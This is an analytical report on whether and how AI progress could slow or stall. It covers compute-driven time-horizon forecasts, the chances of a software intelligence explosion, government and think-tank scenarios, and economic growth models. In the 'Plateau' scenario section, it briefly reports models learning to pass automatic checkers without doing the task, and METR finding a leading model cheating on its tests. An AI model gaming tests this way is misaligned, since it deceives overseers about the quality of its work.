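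The dates also need updating because the starting point has moved. From a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives a one-month horizon around spring 2028, and a four-month doubling time gives one by mid-2027. Even the 80% horizon, starting from about four hours, would reach one month between early 2028 and mid-2029. These dates are rough because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours and mostly cover software. Still, AI systems could pass the milestone that the paper dated to 2033 before a slowdown in 2028 had much effect, and the delay would then fall on harder milestones, such as a one-year horizon.

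### Adding researchers

The proportional result treats compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, where they count labour as about two thirds of research input and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Researchers matter more in the severe cases. With the same constants and the seven-month base, the horizon doubles every 20 months instead of 29 when spending on compute stops growing. When hardware also stops improving, it still doubles about every 50 months instead of not at all. But companies pay for researchers and chips from the same budget, so a funding squeeze would probably slow hiring too, which would bring back the original result.

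Adding automated researchers is a much bigger change. A developer that can't hire a million people in a year might still run a million copies of an AI system. If those copies could do researchers' work, research might speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. The compute-only model excludes this software-only acceleration.

### Could AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

The objection to software-only acceleration is that AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Economists often describe such bottlenecks with a formula that combines compute $K$ and cognitive labour $L$:

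$$v = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of research, and all three quantities equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much compute contributes at present, and $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can speed up research. In that case, if AI researchers increase labour without limit while compute stays at 1, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and $v$ approaches a ceiling of $\alpha^{1/\rho}$.

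Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses this formula with $\alpha$ = 0.5. Critics at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which would limit research to about six times its current speed. Davidson thinks $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so the limit would be at least 32 times the current speed.

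The answer depends just as much on $\alpha$, though:

| Value of $\rho$ | Maximum speed if compute's weight is 1/3 | If 1/2 | If 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3× | 2× | 1.5× |
| −0.4 | 16× | 6× | 3× |
| −0.2 | 243× | 32× | 8× |

The estimate of labour's weight in the appendix on human researchers implies that compute's weight is about one third. An older estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model would imply a compute weight closer to two thirds. With Davidson's lowest value of $\rho$, that difference alone lowers the maximum from 243 to 8.

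Davidson argues that economic estimates exaggerate the bottleneck. Economists estimate $\rho$ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automating research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Those cases also involve adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. AI research can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If researchers make training twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

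One objection is that only experiments close to the size of frontier models are informative, and greater efficiency doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen for ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is his best argument because it rests on what has already happened, but it isn't conclusive. The number of researchers also grew over the same period, and developers may have been drawing on a few old ideas that pay off more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

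In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, the two replaced each other easily. When they allowed for the rising cost of frontier-scale experiments, they found almost no substitution. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle which version is right, so the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale.

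Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware. With a $\gamma$ of 0.454, a 100,000-fold rise would lengthen the time horizon about 190-fold. In a separate analysis, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

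### How much compute past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. Nine innovations needed almost none, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36.

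Barnett's estimate for the transformer is $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in a little over a day. Yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the transformer and its advantage at scale. A discovery that takes little compute can therefore need an enormous amount of training compute to produce large gains. This weakens the assumption that experimental compute limits discovery, but flat training compute could still limit the benefit of new discoveries.

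New research methods might reduce the delay. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale, but nobody knows how many of those exist.

Barnett's data exclude failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and closed developers' unpublished work. They also weight all innovations equally, regardless of how much each one helped. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used rose 2.53-fold a year. This may mean that new ideas take more compute to find, or only that researchers used the chips they had. If that growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, or seven hours on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed.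 A large developer with flat compute could still run many experiments of that size, so a shortage of experimental compute would probably slow discovery only gradually.

### How strong the feedback is now

Software-only acceleration needs a strong enough loop, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong. Progress can accelerate without more compute or more human researchers if

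$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

where $r$ is the percentage improvement in methods from 1% more research effort, $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $s$ is the number of index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. They take $r$ to be about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and $s$ to be about 6.5. So $e$ must exceed 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

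Their estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, seemed to give engineers little or no speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, it was only about 4% per point.

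At 9%, the product $r \times e \times s$ is 0.56. A loop of that strength speeds up progress, but each round adds less than the one before. In steady growth, it would multiply the effect of outside inputs by about 2.3. Progress would still be proportional to growth in those inputs, so AI assistance at this level would not invalidate the main result of Whitfill and colleagues.

That conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, including gains from post-training. With the same growth in inputs, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says its researchers cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

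AI companies' own measures are rising quickly but are hard to convert into research output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try next is much closer to a researcher's work than producing more code, which does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

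OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the 100-fold figure mostly reflects how little the company used coding agents before. Still, the growth suggests that OpenAI's researchers now consider agents worth chips that they could have used for experiments.

Outside tests are less impressive. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. It also reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty,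 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones.

If agents remain limited in this way, they could speed up progress only briefly. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, the developer's overall efficiency would only double. A lasting acceleration also requires AI to take over tasks that only humans can do now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this from making AI research labour cheaper, but it leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether acceleration would continue through a compute slowdown.

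### What an expected slowdown does to the odds

A slowdown also changes the shape of a forecast, because the chance of reaching a milestone in a given year depends on how much new compute that year brings. Let $X$ be the base-10 logarithm of available effective compute, and let $f(X)$ be the probability density that transformative AI needs exactly that much. Then

$$\text{probability of arrival per year} = f(X) \times \frac{dX}{dt}$$

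When compute grows fast, each year it passes many of the levels that a new capability might require. If its logarithmic growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was, the yearly probability of reaching the required level also falls to about a quarter of its former value.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 the effective compute required for transformative AI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 powers of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, transformative AI has an 8.3% chance of arriving in each year, with a median date of the start of 2033 and arrival by 2039 at the latest. If growth instead slows at the start of 2031 to a quarter of a power of ten a year, the probability of arrival before 2031 is still one third, but the probability for each later year falls to about 2%. The median moves to 2039 and the last possible date to 2063.

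The early years therefore matter much more relative to the later ones. With the slowdown, 64% of the probability of transformative AI before 2040 falls before 2031, compared with 33% without it. A forecaster who has not seen transformative AI by 2031 should also revise the median sharply, to 2047 instead of the 2035 expected without the slowdown.

Cotra's forecast shows some of this pattern. In her best guess, the probability that someone can afford the necessary compute rises from 8% by 2030 to 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The average increase falls from 1.9 percentage points a year in the first interval to 0.6 in the second, partly because her growth curves level off. With the superforecasters' slower inputs, Hadshar gives 3%, 20% and 60%, so the chance of waiting beyond 2100 rises from 22% to 40%. The probability for 2030 also falls because those inputs are slower from the start, whereas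 a slowdown that began later would not change the early probabilities.

Real forecasts bend less sharply than the example because nobody knows when growth will slow or by how much. If AI systems become good enough at research before compute growth slows, software-only acceleration could continue progress without more compute, and the long tail would mostly disappear. If they don't, the slowdown also delays the AI systems whose research might have restored faster progress.

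## Scenario reports and expert surveys: how stalls are written and how likely they are judged

Forecasting models can estimate how long a given slowdown would delay AI capabilities, but not how likely the slowdown is. Several governments and think tanks have written scenarios in which progress slows or stops, almost always without saying how likely they are. Surveys give probabilities, though usually for something milder than a stall.

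### How the OECD built its stall

The most detailed official account of a stall is "Progress Stalls", one of four futures for 2030 in an OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues. They based the scenarios on published research, trend extrapolation and interviews with nine computer scientists and roboticists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The paper, published in early February 2026, covers evidence up to October 2025.

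In this future, capabilities plateau soon after 2025. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with better interfaces and more applications. They answer knowledge questions well and handle short, clearly defined tasks. Companies keep adopting them even though they still hallucinate, lose track of long tasks and barely learn from experience.

Hobbs and colleagues offer several possible causes of a stall. Larger models or more reasoning training might stop producing gains, compute and data might run short, or investment might collapse. Public caution or government policy could also halt development. In their scenario, nobody finds another innovation as important as the transformer or the reasoning model either. The stall could occur whether investment falls or stays high.

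Under the growth equation introduced earlier, a collapse in returns to compute could cause a stall by itself, but a shortage of compute or money would usually cause only a slowdown. The scenario treats these causes as interchangeable.

The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The comparison shows that a technology can plateau after rapid growth, but it gives no reason to expect AI to plateau by 2030, because nobody has identified a similar barrier for AI.

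### The arguments for and against

The paper's case for a stall starts with signs that bigger models were already disappointing their developers. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, users preferred neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 to an updated GPT-4o, although GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per output token. These votes are weak evidence about capability, however. GPT-5 solved 99.6% of the problems on a high-school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 42%. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that users disliked GPT-5's reserved tone, and some of the experts they consulted noted that most people never ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference in capability.

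Reasoning training might also fail to carry over from mathematics and programming to other work, and the compute used for it could not keep growing tenfold a year beyond about 2026. Researchers can also run out of new ideas, as they did in past "AI winters", when research stagnated. AI might also fail to make people more productive. In one set of randomised trials, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks, but in another trial experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI. If the second result were typical, AI would do little to speed up its own development, and investors might lose patience.

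Hobbs and colleagues argue against a stall on the grounds that researchers will probably find some useful new methods by 2030, as they have in the past. They also expect scaling and reasoning training to deliver at least incremental improvements, even if the gains disappoint. These are good objections to a complete halt, but not to a slowdown. Most of the arguments for a stall also support a slowdown better, since they show how growth could weaken but not why it would stop.

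### The numbers behind "stalls" and "slows"

The scenarios become testable in an annex that gives each one a time horizon. For software, the paper starts from a horizon of 137 minutes, doubling every seven months. (Its text elsewhere gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes. That is probably a slip, because 2 hours 17 minutes is 137 minutes.)

"Progress Stalls" puts the 2030 horizon at twice the observed level. Doubling gives 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours, but the paper lists 4 hours. On the existing trend, the horizon would have doubled in seven months.

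In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If the first takes seven months, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_n = 7\,(1 + 1.3 + \dots + 1.3^{\,n-1}) = 7 \times \frac{1.3^n - 1}{0.3}$$

Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives these dates:

| Doubling | Months it takes | Completed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | March 2026 | 4.6 hours |
| 2 | 9.1 | December 2026 | 9.1 hours |
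| 3 | 11.8 | December 2027 | 18 hours |
| 4 | 15.4 | March 2029 | 37 hours |
| 5 | 20.0 | November 2030 | 73 hours |

June 2030 is 58 months after the start. Setting $T_n$ to 58 gives $1.3^n = 3.49$ and $n = 4.76$, so the horizon is $137 \times 2^{4.76}$ minutes, or about 62 hours. The paper lists 2 days, which matches if it uses 24-hour days and rounds down, as it seems to have done with the 4 hours.

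The conversion makes the scenario sound weaker than it is, because 62 hours of skilled work is nearly eight working days. The paper's "month" is also a calendar month of about 730 hours, more than four times the 167-hour working month used for the delay estimates in the previous section.

By mid-2030 the doubling time in "Progress Slows" has risen to about 24 months, close to the 29 months that flat spending might produce, as calculated earlier from a seven-month base. The 30% behind this rise is an assumption, not an estimate of any particular bottleneck.

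If the doubling time did not change, the horizon would reach about 710 hours by mid-2030. That is 11 or 12 times the horizon in the slowing-progress scenario and about 156 times the horizon in the stall scenario.

### What happened next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after the paper's evidence ended but before the paper was published. METR measured that model's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, the week the paper came out.

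The first of these measurements is weaker evidence against the scenario than it appears, because METR's January 2026 revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes. The stall level is twice GPT-5's estimate, or about 7 hours on the revised scale, and Opus 4.5 was still below that. Opus 4.6 was well above the stall level on either scale.

AI systems reached a 12-hour horizon in February, which was also ahead of the OECD's other paths. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. That path reaches 12 hours in November 2026 if it starts from 137 minutes, or in late July if it starts from the revised 214 minutes. At 80% reliability, the paper gives GPT-5 a horizon of 26 minutes, so the paper's stall level would be 52 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at that reliability in spring 2026.

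These measurements refute a plateau at 2025 levels in software, but they are weaker evidence about other work. The paper's baselines for using a computer, navigating websites and controlling a simulated robot arm were all under three minutes, and the horizon for autonomous driving was doubling only every 20 months. One variant of the stall, "AI as a Narrow Tool", even includes progress in programming and mathematics that does not spread to other fields. But its systems cannot link tasks together to pursue larger goals over long periods, which is hard to reconcile with 12-hour software projects.

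The OECD's other measure would not settle whether progress had stalled or only slowed. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and robotic intelligence, with 5 meaning roughly human level. "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" end with identical scores on five of these abilities, because the expected gains there are smaller than one point.

A later plateau is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that progress could continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop. How much a year of progress should reassure a forecaster depends on when they expected trouble. Suppose (the number is invented) that progress has a 5% chance of stopping permanently in each year from 2026 to 2030. The chance of a stall by the end of 2030 is then

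$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

After one year without a stall, four years of risk remain and the chance that AI will have stalled by 2030 is 19%. The original scenario has failed, but this probability has barely changed. It changes even less for someone who thinks the risk is concentrated after 2028, when budgets may level off. The level of the plateau changes much more. If progress had stopped in late 2026, the software horizon would have been at least 16 hours, more than three times the OECD's figure for 2030.

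### Two British slowdowns

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios in June 2026, with evidence that included the 12-hour result. It organises them around six "critical uncertainties", each scored from 1 to 5: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, worker displacement and international cooperation.

A score of 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than today's, and the office lists continued improvement among its key findings. It adds that companies could find better ways to use existing models even if progress slowed sharply.

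"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability. In both, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts where answers are easy to verify, but it needs occasional human help and does poorly on open-ended work. Progress slows after 2028 in both scenarios. In "Slow Burn", the causes are scarce compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised jobs. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce.

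Both worlds have about equally capable frontier models and a market correction in 2028, but they otherwise have little in common. In "Slow Burn", public opposition and doubts about reliability limit adoption, and defences mostly keep up with AI-enabled attacks. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones, so adoption is wider and misuse is much harder to contain. A government that prepared for a slowdown by planning only for "Slow Burn" would be badly surprised by "Open Frontier".

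The Government Office for Science also considers how a plateau might end. It suggests that a slowdown caused by the limits of current designs would give developers a reason to look for new ones, and that a sudden success in the 2030s could catch institutions off guard after years of slow change.

### A plateau with two endings

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a more detailed story called "Plateau". The report uses evidence up to April 2025. In the story, developers use up the good text on the internet, and synthetic text proves costly and ineffective. They then rely on reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, but each field needs its own checker, and models learn to pass the checks without doing the task. Meanwhile, a trade war and disappointing products discourage investors.

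Because the story has dates, readers can check it. In it, progress has "further plateaued" by late 2026, and companies lack the money and data to train larger models. Neither happened, and both index scores and the largest cloud companies' investment kept rising through 2026. The story was closer on coding agents, which did become routine, and on the problem with checkers. METR found a leading model cheating on its tests, but this problem did not stop progress.

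The story splits in 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times as much compute as any public model. In "A bright winter", the result is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and the industry turns to cheaper, more practical products. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and a rival's freely available model then fuels a wave of cyberattacks. This second ending describes a pause in progress, although it is labelled a plateau.

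The think tank also assumed that the largest training run of 2024 used $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. In "Plateau", compute grows 2.5-fold a year at first, and the growth rate is multiplied by 0.7 each year. If that factor applies to the percentage increase, growth of 150% becomes 105%, then 74%, 51% and 36%, and the largest run grows about 18-fold in five years, compared with about 3,100-fold at a constant fivefold a year. Compute growth therefore slows drastically in this scenario along with the returns, although the summary emphasises that AI progress falters before scaling reaches its limits.

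A count of such scenarios can't be used as a probability because of how the Centre for Future Generations chose them. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that were inconsistent or implausible, but also some plausible ones that were less relevant to policy. It left the data shortage and a global recession out of the nine questions because it saw them as causes of the other outcomes. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

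### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | When progress weakens | Main cause | State of the frontier in 2030 | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "Progress Stalls" | Soon after 2025 | Any of several | Close to 2025 systems, with a software horizon of about 4 hours | None |
| OECD, "Progress Slows" | After 2025 | Methods mature and returns fall | Software horizon of about 62 hours | None |
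| UK, "Slow Burn" | After 2028 | Compute, design and data limits | Nearly all code written by AI, weak on open-ended work | None |
| UK, "Open Frontier" | After 2028 | Conflict disrupts chip supply | Same as "Slow Burn" | None |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Plateau" | By late 2026 | Data shortage, weak agents, lack of funding | Story ends in 2029, with either useful but limited tools or capable agents | None |

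The expected date of a stall has moved from 2025 or 2026 in the older work to after 2028 in the newest, partly because each report has to start from the present. But a prediction that always lies two or three years ahead deserves some suspicion unless it comes with an explanation of what will be different by then. The limits on power, investment and RL training described above give the 2028 date more support than the earlier dates had.

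The three groups are also not independent of one another, so their agreement that a slowdown is plausible is weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be. The writing team of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave input to the OECD paper, which then contributed to that report, according to the OECD's website. The British scenarios cite the same report. Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper, are among the people whom the Centre for Future Generations thanks for their contributions. All three groups rely on Epoch AI's data.

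### What experts and forecasters expect

The nine experts the OECD interviewed expected capabilities in 2030 to be in line with "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Some considered a halt plausible, but it was not the group's central expectation. Hobbs and colleagues don't report how many held each view, and the interviewees, chosen for their expertise, are not a representative sample of the field.

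In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about slow progress in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes a few hundred computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as closest to reality. The average expert answered about 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving about half for moderate.

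In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Systems could improve substantially after 2025 and still fit that description, so a true stall can account for only part of the 28%. Respondents also had to predict their colleagues' verdict, and that prediction may differ from the probability they would assign to the scenario themselves.

Forecasters' past errors suggest that such estimates may be too high. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025. One result can't show that a group is biased, but the same superforecasters also underestimated growth in hardware and spending.

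AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 estimate from the same question a year before.

We can learn little about a stall from these dates. Someone who expects slow, steady progress and someone who expects a long plateau followed by a breakthrough could both answer 2047. Researchers were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers exclude delays caused by a war or similar shock.

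Forecasts of specific test results are easier to compare with a scenario. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 1.21, the same value the think tank used in its fastest scenario. Its slower scenarios, including "Plateau", add only about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time, so Metaculus forecasters expected several times as much progress as "Plateau" allowed. The think tank kept 0.75 as its baseline because the newer models that it knew of in 2025 had taken only part of the test, so this comparison doesn't show whether the forecasters were right.

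Unlike most scenario writers, the AI Futures Project wrote a detailed story about very fast progress, *AI 2027*. It projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. The Centre for Future Generations used that projection as a reference for its own growth rates, which start at 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in its fastest scenario. These starting rates are close, so much of the difference between a plateau and a takeoff comes from assumptions about returns, later growth and automated research.

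### What a stall scenario has to state

The failures above suggest what a scenario needs if people are to plan with it and learn from its mistakes. "Progress Stalls" meets some of these requirements:

| Requirement | In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which trend fails | Returns, compute, data, investment, adoption or policy | A choice between them |
| When and why | Soon after 2025, at "fundamental limits" | A mechanism that explains the date |
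| Level reached | Time horizons in seven fields and scores for nine abilities | A rule for updating the level as models and tests change |
| What still grows | Adoption, applications and ease of use | Whether chips, budgets and methods keep improving |
| Probability | None | A range, with the reasoning behind it |
| Early signs | None | Measurements that would change before capabilities stop |
| What would refute it | Not stated, though the time horizons make a test possible | A result and a date that would count as failure |

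The paper is strongest on the level reached, because it gives a specific figure of 4 hours. Vaguer scenarios look safer only because no result can contradict them. The 4-hour figure made it possible to show, within days of publication, that the scenario had failed for software.

Naming the trend that fails matters because the right response depends on it. If investment collapses, chips become plentiful and governments or universities could afford to continue the research, but cheap chips help much less if returns to compute collapse. The choice of trend also determines whether the outcome is a stall. If a writer assumes flat budgets from 2028, for example, the horizon would still double every 16 to 29 months on the earlier estimates, so the writer would have to call the result a slowdown or add a second failure.

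A second failure makes the scenario less likely, and writing down the steps shows by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that budgets have a 30% chance of levelling off by 2028. If they do, hardware has a 25% chance of stagnating too, partly because chipmakers then have less reason to invest. If both happen, there is a 50% chance that neither new methods nor AI researchers make up for it. The probability of a stall by this route is

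$$0.30 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 \approx 4\%$$

A collapse in returns would be a separate route to a stall, with its own probability. A critic who thinks AI researchers would almost certainly find a way around the shortage can change the last number and recalculate the total. The OECD's statement that all four futures are plausible gives the critic no such number to change. Hobbs and colleagues are right that the uncertainty is too great for a precise figure, but a finance ministry would still learn something different from a range of 2% to 10% than from a range of 20% to 40%.

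The early signs of a stall depend on which trend the scenario breaks. If budgets stayed flat, cancelled data centres and shrinking chip orders would appear a year or more before the largest training runs stopped growing. If returns fell, the early signs would be poor results in developers' own scaling comparisons, so a government would need access to those internal results to get the warning.

The test for failure has to be equally specific. A stall scenario that starts in 2028 might count as refuted if, by the end of 2029, any developer's model had doubled 2028's best time horizon on the same tasks at a similar cost per task. The tasks must stay the same because different sets can give different time horizons for the same model, such as 137 and 214 minutes.

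## Economic models and market data: what a stall would do to growth, jobs and investment

The economic effects of a stall depend on which trend fails. If more compute stops improving models, developers have little reason to buy hardware for bigger training runs, so orders for new chips fall. Existing chips lose value because they are left mostly running today's models. If compute still improves models but stops getting cheaper, developers keep buying chips and existing ones hold their value. AI labour stays costly, and the best models go to the customers who can pay for them.

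*IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a similar contrast drawn by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2026. In one IMF scenario, AI falls short of expectations or earns too little, and investors lose confidence. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices plunge. In another, AI works as promised but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, which is a shortage rather than a permanent end to cheaper hardware. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers for a while, but the productivity gains eventually arrive.

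### How growth models treat frozen capability

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He divides the economy into tasks and uses a standard result from growth accounting:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Acemoglu takes about 19.9% of tasks to be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. He assumes that using AI will be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks. AI lowers the total cost of these tasks by about 14.4%. The gain in productivity over the whole decade is therefore

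$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.66\%$$

In this calculation, a scaling-law breakdown freezes the share of tasks that AI can do, while stagnant compute prices hold back the share for which using AI is profitable. The first row below is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other rows change his inputs for illustration.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those where AI pays | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
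|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |

Acemoglu's estimate is already close to a stall scenario, because he based task exposure on ratings of early language models and did not assume that AI would learn many new tasks. Even so, the gain he estimates could more than quadruple with no improvement in capability if AI became worth using for every exposed task. A stall in late 2026 would also leave AI much more capable than the AI he considered.

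Official estimates are higher. In 2025 the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries such as the United States and Britain, which compounds to between 4% and 14%. Labour productivity isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's measure because it also rises when workers get more equipment, but even his estimate for GDP is only around 1%. The OECD assumed faster adoption, and its highest scenario also assumed that AI could help with more tasks. In January 2026, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) estimated that AI productivity gains could raise American and global activity by 0.3% in that year alone. In October the IMF still said that faster productivity growth "remains to be seen", according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy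 squeeze persists* (2026).

Acemoglu's formula is an approximation for small changes and becomes unreliable for large ones. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, would raise total output by only 20%. Even that gain assumes people want twice as much law and banking. If they want everything in the same proportions as before, the three industries need half as many resources, which frees up 10% of the economy's total and raises output by about 11%.

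After a stall, the most important bottleneck is the tasks that AI still can't do. Suppose that AI can do a fraction $f$ of all tasks at negligible cost, that people move to the remaining tasks, and that the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Output can then rise by at most a factor of $1/(1-f)$. The maximum is 1.25 times today's output if AI stalls at 20% of tasks, 2 times at 50%, and 10 times at 90%. The gain might take decades to arrive, but once it has, AI stops adding to growth.

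Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh let $f$ change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and advances in computing let machines handle ever more complex ones. In one scenario, human work can become complex without limit, so people always have something left to do and wages can keep rising. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and 5 in the other, and wages eventually collapse.

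In the model, automation lowers wages by pushing people out of tasks, while new machines and buildings raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. A stall stops the first process but not the second, so by this logic wages that had fallen during rapid automation should start to recover. Workers whose tasks AI already does might still lose out, because companies would keep adopting existing systems. The IMF's managing director says AI will affect about 40% of jobs over time, counting those it improves as well as those it eliminates, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

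Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) makes the pace of automation depend on investment. Effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute used to run the models determines how many AI workers there are. Their output pays for more chips and research, which lets AI do more tasks. Under assumptions that lead to full automation, this feedback loop produces growth far faster than any large economy has recorded. Epoch AI presents the model as a way to explore these dynamics, not as a precise forecast.

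If scaling laws broke down in GATE, more training would no longer enable AI to do new tasks. Developers could still run more AI workers, but they would all compete for the same jobs. There might be many of them, since Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the chips companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If instead compute stopped getting cheaper, AI could keep learning new tasks, but each additional AI worker would cost as much as the last.

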